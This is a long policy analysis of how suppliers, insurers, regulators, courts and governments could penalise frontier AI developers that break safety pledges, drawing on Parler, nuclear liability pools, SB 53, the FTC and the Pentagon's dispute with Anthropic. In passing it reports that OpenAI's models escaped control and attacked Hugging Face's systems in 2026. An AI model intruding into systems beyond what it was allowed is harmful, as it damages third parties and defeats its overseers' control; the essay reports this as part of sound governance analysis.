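Amazon acted far more decisively against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After a mob stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January and Apple did the same the next day. Amazon, which hosted the network, gave Parler about a day's notice and then suspended its account, which took Parler offline. Amazon said that over the preceding weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that it no longer believed Parler could control such content.

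Parler sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. On 21 January the judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. Parler came back online in mid-February with a smaller host, and Apple agreed that spring to readmit the app after Parler improved its moderation.

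It is unclear why suppliers were harder on Parler than on Grok. Grok's behavior was visible to anyone on X, and Apple had concluded that the app violated its rules. Legal uncertainty may have mattered more to the payment companies. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that liability for AI-generated images was uncertain, partly because the platform itself was producing them. But Amazon cut Parler off without waiting for a court to decide whether its posts were illegal.

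The size of the target seems a better explanation. Parler and Civitai were small companies that suppliers could drop without losing much. X was a major network whose owner had the money and political connections to fight back. Amazon also acted after Apple and Google had already removed Parler, so it was not acting alone. Apple confronted xAI without any public support from Google. These are only a few cases, and Apple may have thought that a private threat would work better. But if size matters, suppliers will be least willing to punish the companies that train the most powerful models.

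Apple's secrecy also limited what its threat could achieve. If Apple had made public its finding that Grok was in violation, payment companies and advertisers would have had a respectable reason to act too, and other developers might have taken more care.

### How suppliers do on the five tests

Suppliers can easily recognise a breach of their own rules, but a broken safety pledge is harder to detect. Apple, for example, could download Grok and see what it produced. But a cloud company can't see whether a developer tested a model properly before release. Like a business customer, it would need an independent auditor and a contract that named the pledge.

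Cloud, chip and app-store companies could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, especially if two large suppliers acted together. Against Google, Meta and xAI, the better options are probably withholding future Nvidia chips and removing their apps from the app stores. Even those would not work well against Google, which makes its own AI chips and runs one of the two stores.

Refusing to supply a developer would cost some companies much more than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could survive the loss of a few billion dollars, but OpenAI accounts for almost half of Oracle's backlog. A suspension would also hurt blameless users of the developer's models, such as hospitals and banks. A supplier would therefore do better to withhold new training capacity and leave existing services running. This would slow the developer's next model without cutting off its customers, and would cost the supplier less,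 provided it could rent the capacity to someone else.

The main weakness is that suppliers have little reason to take part. A supplier that suspended a developer would lose business to rival suppliers, and no guild or purchasing group exists to punish suppliers that keep selling. A legal duty to act on a regulator's finding would change this. Without one, suppliers would have to write the penalty into their contracts before a breach, while the developer still needed their capacity and they did not yet depend on its payments.

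Parler's case suggests that a supplier acting alone, under a clear contract, can lawfully cut off a customer. An agreement among Amazon, Google and Microsoft to suspend OpenAI would carry much more legal risk, because all three sell AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

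## Could insurers refuse cover to a developer that breaks its pledges?

Insurers routinely turn away risky customers. An insurer that has to pay for the harm a developer causes will lose money if it charges a careless developer too little, so it has its own reason to refuse cover. The Maghribi merchant had a similar reason to avoid a known cheat, since he wanted to protect his goods. Amazon and Oracle have no such reason to suspend a developer that pays its bills.

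In late 2026, however, frontier developers hold little insurance for their size, and insurers that worry about AI are mostly excluding all AI from their cover. Insurers would have far more power if the law required developers to carry insurance and to pay for harm even when nobody could prove carelessness.

### How insurers influence their customers

An insurer can charge a riskier customer more. In a hypothetical example, a developer buys $300 million of cover, and its insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The annual premium, before expenses and profit, is $12 million. If an auditor then finds that the developer skipped safety tests it had promised, the insurer might raise its estimate to 6% and the premium to $18 million. The extra $6 million would be less than an hour's revenue for Anthropic at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

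Conditions of cover can be harsher, because a company that doesn't meet them can lose its policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said in its application that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that it mostly did not. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. A developer that told its insurer it would follow its safety framework, and then didn't, could likewise lose its cover when it needed to claim.

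Insurers can also send inspectors, as factory and boiler insurers have long done, or refuse to cover a customer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 and that encouraged people to build in brick. But refusal can fail. In 1781 the same company stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, and three years later some disgruntled owners founded a rival that would insure them.

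Reinsurers, which insure insurers, could make a refusal harder for a developer to get around. An insurer that covers a frontier developer could face a claim too large to pay alone, so it passes part of the risk to a reinsurer such as Munich Re or Swiss Re and accepts the reinsurer's terms. Only a few companies can take on risks of that size. If they all declined to back policies for a developer that had broken a pledge and not put it right, ordinary insurers would have to refuse cover too, even if they had never agreed to a boycott.

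Shipping shows how powerful refusing cover can be. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require this cover, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports plummeted. Shipowners had few alternatives because a small group of mutual insurers covers most of the world's ocean-going ships and buys reinsurance jointly. But these insurers acted on government orders, and Japan kept some of the oil flowing by guaranteeing tankers itself.

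### The retreat from AI

According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. Most of the applications use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for much of the industry. W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

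Insurers have two main reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They can't see how a customer uses AI or whether it has precautions in place, and a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurance normally relies on most policyholders not claiming at the same time.

CSIS seems to overstate the role of insurance so far when it calls it the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. AIG has secured permission to exclude AI from its policies but says it has no current plans to do so. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves courts to decide whether they cover it. Business spending on AI has also more than quadrupled in a year. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that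 there had been very few claims, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle had good reason to argue against broad exclusions, because brokers earn their living by arranging cover, but insurers can check how many claims there have been.

Some specialist firms do sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. AIUC insures only businesses whose AI agents meet its safety standard, which outside evaluators check every quarter. Cover on such terms could discipline an AI developer, but these amounts are much too small for one.

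### What frontier developers have insured

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, although Semafor noted that accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

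The developers can manage without much of this cover. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and a policy the size of OpenAI's would add about 0.2% to that. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent and is unlikely to refuse it cover. OpenAI's standard terms also limit what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, so much of the risk falls on the customer. The limit doesn't apply to third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models attacked it.

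Insurers may have more influence over the people who run a developer. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders, for example for misleading investors. A listed developer that publicly broke a safety pledge could face such a suit, so its insurer has a direct interest in whether it keeps its pledges. Directors also want this cover because without it they could lose their own money. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance, but companies often pay more for it as they prepare to go public, so the increase may be unrelated to safety.

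### Does refusal follow the developer's conduct?

A blanket exclusion doesn't punish developers for breaking pledges, because it treats those that keep them the same way. If Maghribi merchants had stopped hiring agents altogether, honest agents would have been no better off than those who stole. Under Berkley's wording, a hospital loses its cover whether the developer of its model kept every pledge or broke them all, so a developer that spent more on safety gains no advantage.

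No insurer is publicly known to have refused cover to a frontier developer, or charged it more, because it broke a pledge. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents. CSIS presents plans for new exclusions as the industry's response to the AI attacks of that summer, but this confirmation came six days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. The agent exclusion would presumably apply to every developer's agents, including agents that had never attacked anyone.

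Insurers could do better by making a customer's premium depend on its AI supplier's record. They already ask customers about their own precautions. Beazley, for instance, requires them to answer structured questions about AI governance. Insurers could add a surcharge for businesses that keep using a model whose developer has not repaired a breach. In the earlier example, where switching developers cost each customer $200,000, a surcharge of $100,000 would be enough to make each of them switch. Insurers would have their own reason to add the surcharge if the breach made claims more likely.

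This may be the most promising route for insurers, because a hospital needs insurance far more than Anthropic does. But if everyone moved to the same rival, a fault in that rival's model would affect even more policyholders at once.

### Do insurers make good regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often do a government regulator's job, and sometimes do it better. Insurers collect detailed information about losses, and competition rewards those that judge risks accurately and help customers reduce them.

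Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the means or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer can protect itself by charging more, limiting what it pays or excluding some risks from cover, which may be cheaper than preventing harm. Insurers can also free ride on safety research that a competitor pays for.

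Car insurance supports the optimists. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that US insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars prevent crashes with pedestrians. Because the insurers pay for accidents, they want accurate ratings. Cyber insurance, which is a better match for AI, supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow demands on security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

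CSIS accepts much of this criticism but blames the lack of shared incident data, auditable standards and means of verification. It wants governments to build all three for AI, partly by licensing independent organisations to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, sponsored the research. Better information would help, but it would not make a developer buy insurance or stop another insurer from offering easier terms.

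On frontier AI, the sceptics currently have the stronger case. Car insurers can tell which precautions work because they see millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An insurer's losses are also capped by the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the harm comes to $300 million or $300 billion, so it has little reason to care about pledges meant to prevent the very worst outcomes.

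### How nuclear operators came to watch one another

The American nuclear industry faced the same problem of losses too large for insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, liability for an accident works in layers:

1. The operator carries $500 million of insurance from a pool of private insurers.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. This layer comes to nearly $16 billion.
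3. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

The second layer gives even an operator with a perfect record a financial interest in how other operators run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and rate each plant. The operators jointly own another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even if nothing has gone wrong.

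Operators faced pressure from their peers as well as from premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO shared its ratings with the assembled chief executives, so they knew when a company had done badly. The title refers to the operators' fear that an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all.

Even this system depended on a regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives left the following year. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

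AI developers could copy parts of this arrangement. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and his co-authors work at AIUC, which sells AI insurance. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that sharing liability would give frontier developers a reason to monitor each other. If five developers had to contribute equally to a $20 billion pool, each could owe $4 billion for a catastrophe at any of them. That is about three weeks of Anthropic's revenue, enough to give it a reason to check whether xAI had run its tests.

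CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers easily. The United States has roughly 100 reactors under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and a single fault could cause losses across them. This is a serious problem for deciding who pays whom after an accident, but it matters less for policing pledges, because frontier developers are well known and even fewer in number than reactor operators.

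Competition is a bigger obstacle. Most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing their plants to one another. OpenAI would be much less willing to let Anthropic's engineers inspect an unreleased model. A mutual could hire independent inspectors instead, but its owners might still agree to be lenient with one another. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak frankly. If an AI mutual did the same, customers and suppliers would not learn of a breach from it.

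### Strict liability and compulsory cover

Two legal changes would give insurers leverage. One is strict liability, which makes a person or company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts someone. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim of an AI accident would have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful development looks like. Strict liability would make claims more likely to succeed, so insurers would have more reason to prevent accidents.

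Developers could still pay those claims themselves unless the law required them to buy insurance and didn't accept a captive as the insurer. A developer that no insurer would cover could then not legally operate. Higher premiums would also matter more. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the rise in risk from 4% to 6% in the earlier example would cost the developer an extra $400 million a year instead of $6 million.

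Insurers can't supply anything like that amount yet. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that they could offer cover in the billions for risks from AI agents by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates, and predicts that the worst catastrophes will need other arrangements. If Congress required cover before it was available, the requirement would in effect ban every frontier developer, including those that had kept their pledges. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) tries to avoid this by combining compulsory insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on that for nuclear power.

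Liability has gained political support faster than compulsory cover. The Trump administration embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

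Europe has gone further by extending strict liability to software, including AI, in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, and Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks it keeps the limitations that made the old version largely ineffective. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

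Neither legal change would automatically penalize a developer for breaking a pledge. An insurer cares whether a developer is likely to cause claims, and a missing risk tier in a safety report may not affect that. Insurance would protect such pledges only if the policy required the developer to follow its published framework. However, an insurer could also respond to changes that break no pledge, which a coalition concerned only with breaches would have to ignore. For example, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which broke no pledge, an insurer that thought the change made an accident more likely could have raised the company's premium.

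### Who would refuse first?

Insurers do well on the test of whether they could afford to refuse cover. A large insurer that turned away OpenAI would lose one premium among many thousands, whereas Oracle would lose almost half of its backlog by doing the same. Insurers can also demand information as a condition of cover, so they are more likely than most customers to recognise a breach, but they would still need auditors to interpret that information. A June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the strongest ones.

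Insurers' greatest weakness is their limited ability to hurt the developer, at least while cover is optional. They also can't rely on one another to refuse cover, because a rival can always offer easier terms, as in Philadelphia. Reinsurers could prevent this if enough of them applied the same rule, and each might do so on its own to avoid a ruinous claim. An explicit agreement among them would be riskier. American insurers' partial exemption from antitrust law does not cover boycotts, and legal threats helped break up the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers that had made joint climate commitments.

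## Could governments act together, and would they punish the right conduct?

Governments can force a frontier developer to do what customers, suppliers and insurers can only ask it to do. They can turn a pledge into a legal duty and fine developers that break it. They can also stop buying a developer's models, shut it out of a market, or decide who may buy advanced chips.

American officials used or threatened to use all of these powers in 2026. They were harshest on Anthropic, which had refused to lift two restrictions on how the military could use its models.

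### Pledges that now carry penalties

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show by other means that it does.

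| Law | Maximum fine | In force | Known fines on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | None |

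Only the European fine is large enough to affect a frontier developer's decisions. In the earlier example, Anthropic gained $570 million by skipping a promised test. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. The fine would therefore outweigh the gain if Anthropic saw more than about a 28% chance of paying it in full. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost much more.

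SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February, without breaking the law. The European code makes this harder because it specifies much of what a framework must contain.

The Californian law also has a gap, which the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's models had injured nobody. Legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats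 New York’s to Finish Line*. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Suing over misleading claims

Consumer-protection laws cover more pledges than the new AI laws do. A company that advertises a precaution it doesn't take may be deceiving its customers, even if no AI law requires the precaution.

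California began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office announced its lawsuit against OpenAI in mid-November in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges both deception and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large, according to Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California might win on the nuisance claim without proving that OpenAI broke a pledge, because that claim doesn't depend on a promise.

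The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices nationally, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

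This was a change of course for the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Two years earlier he had argued that the agency was stretching its authority when it penalised the maker of an AI writing tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan attributes the change to the attack on Hugging Face. He also cites reports that the investigation includes METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR may have useful evidence, but if evaluators come to expect subpoenas, developers may show them less.

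The FTC usually can't fine a company for deceiving people the first time. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook settled FTC charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. An AI developer might therefore pay little under federal law for its first broken pledge, but could pay a great deal for a second.

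The same power could be used against developers that obey other governments. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws. The agency warned that these companies risked deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the plan to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed its powers.

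### The White House accord

President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Under its main terms, each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

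The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the following:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

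The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Outsiders should find it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines that do exist don't require anyone to publish the results. A company could choose a friendly auditor, show it very little and still meet every deadline.

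It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke its commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could enforce it. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and didn't might well have deceived the public, so he is probably right about the clearest cases. But the agency would have to choose to act, and its chair is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

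Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, had little faith in the accord. She told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The accord states that turning its terms into law over time may make sense.

Congress had not done so by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, described three main proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI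 companies. The framework the White House proposed in March, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would instead override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The military began using its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. But the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

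In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. According to Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, it threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to make it remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that it was too valuable to do without.

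Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. Within about a day, Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors to end all business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March. Chatham House notes that governments had previously used such labels only for Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky.

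The government had serious reasons to object to the limits. Hegseth argued that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail. The Pentagon could also argue that elected officials and the law, not a software company's executives, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

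These reasons may justify buying from another company, as any customer can, and may even justify keeping Claude out of the systems that contractors build for the military. But they don't explain why a contractor should be forbidden to use Claude for its payroll.

OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". Alais describes its safeguards as apparently similar to those Anthropic wanted. If they really were similar, the limits alone can't explain why the government punished Anthropic. But according to excerpts OpenAI published, the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied many of the limits to existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to lawful uses. The companies may have disagreed less about surveillance and weapons than about who would have the final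 say.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with the company.
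- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the disputed uses, and rejected its claim of retaliation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court saw "ample support" for the label.

The surviving designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Because of Lin's ruling, contractors can still buy Claude for other purposes, and Amazon can sell Anthropic computing power without giving up its military business. Anthropic was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision. Four days after Anthropic lost,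 Amodei signed the White House accord.

Anthropic claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon contract was worth only about 1% of what the company earned in the first half of 2026, so nearly all of that loss must have come from other customers. The company still grew very quickly. But Hegseth's original order would have extended to its suppliers too, and no customer boycott has threatened nearly as much.

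The episode also gave developers a reason to abandon safeguards. Anthropic had kept a published restriction at some disadvantage to itself, and the government punished it for doing so. Another developer in the same position might reasonably conclude that quietly dropping a restriction is safer than defending it. A sanctioning coalition that included the Pentagon would need to agree in writing that keeping a pledge could never count as misconduct.

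### Attorneys general acting together

American states are better than most groups at joint action. Eight of them (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

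These suits could become expensive. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people in the state and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion. A pause would also delay OpenAI's next model, though courts may well refuse to order a pause in a case about a chatbot.

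The litigation against Meta over social media shows what a larger group can achieve. Forty-two attorneys general took part in 2023. By October 2026, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Attorneys general have good reasons to join such cases. Most are elected, and suing a company that voters believe has harmed children is popular. States that stay out of a joint settlement may also get none of the money, so free riding is a much smaller problem among states than among business customers.

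However, the same incentives draw attorneys general towards harms that voters can see. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, but children's safety has united both parties before. A developer that skips a promised test for loss of control has not yet injured anyone, and few voters will have heard of the test. California's suit comes closer to punishing a broken pledge, but the state sued only after an attack on another company.

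Suing a single developer may also look unfair. OpenAI answered the eight states by listing its protections for teenagers and asking for rules that "apply to the entire AI industry". It has a point, because if several developers share a fault and the states pursue only the best-known one, the others have an incentive to be less conspicuous.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Governments could also put pressure on one another. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole countries. It would work roughly as follows:

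1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how governments oversee AI.
2. It examines whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them, and certifies those that do. It doesn't certify individual companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.

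Trager and colleagues suggested requiring countries to enforce both bans to be certified, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate. Kandori found the same solution for communities whose members would rather not punish anyone, and a certificate could be valuable enough to make it work.

Aviation already has a version of this, with a clear standard, a limited penalty and a way to get the penalty lifted. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which meant Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. It restored Mexico's rating in September 2023, after the Mexican authorities improved their supervision.

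It also fell on Mexican airlines that had done nothing wrong, and the same would happen with AI. If the United States lost its certificate because it supervised xAI badly, other countries would have to turn away Anthropic's models too. That might be useful, since it would give Anthropic a reason to press for stricter supervision of xAI, much as American nuclear operators do. But the sanction would not punish a developer for breaking a pledge unless the developer's own government enforced the pledge.

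Chips offer more direct leverage, because American companies design most of the best ones. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and made it easier for companies that met security standards to buy chips. This was the closest any government had come to making computing power conditional on good practice. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. After that deal, other countries could reasonably doubt that Washington would keep a restriction in place for the sake of safety.

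Export controls wouldn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from buying chips in the United States. To cut off an American developer, the government would need a law that let it stop domestic chip sales or require a licence to train large models.

### China and the wish to host developers

Governments that could punish developers also want them to succeed. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California's Attorney General not to oppose its corporate restructuring. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The state had used its power to oppose the restructuring to obtain a safety pledge, which few others have managed. But it had also shown how much it wanted to keep the company, and a developer that knows this can threaten to leave. Such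 a threat evidently has limits, because California sued OpenAI 13 months later.

Rivalry with China has a similar effect on the federal government. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in spring 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Amodei spoke at the White House about the need to win the AI race and to do so safely. Developers know that if officials believe a few months' delay could give China the lead, they will hesitate to stop an American developer from releasing a model.

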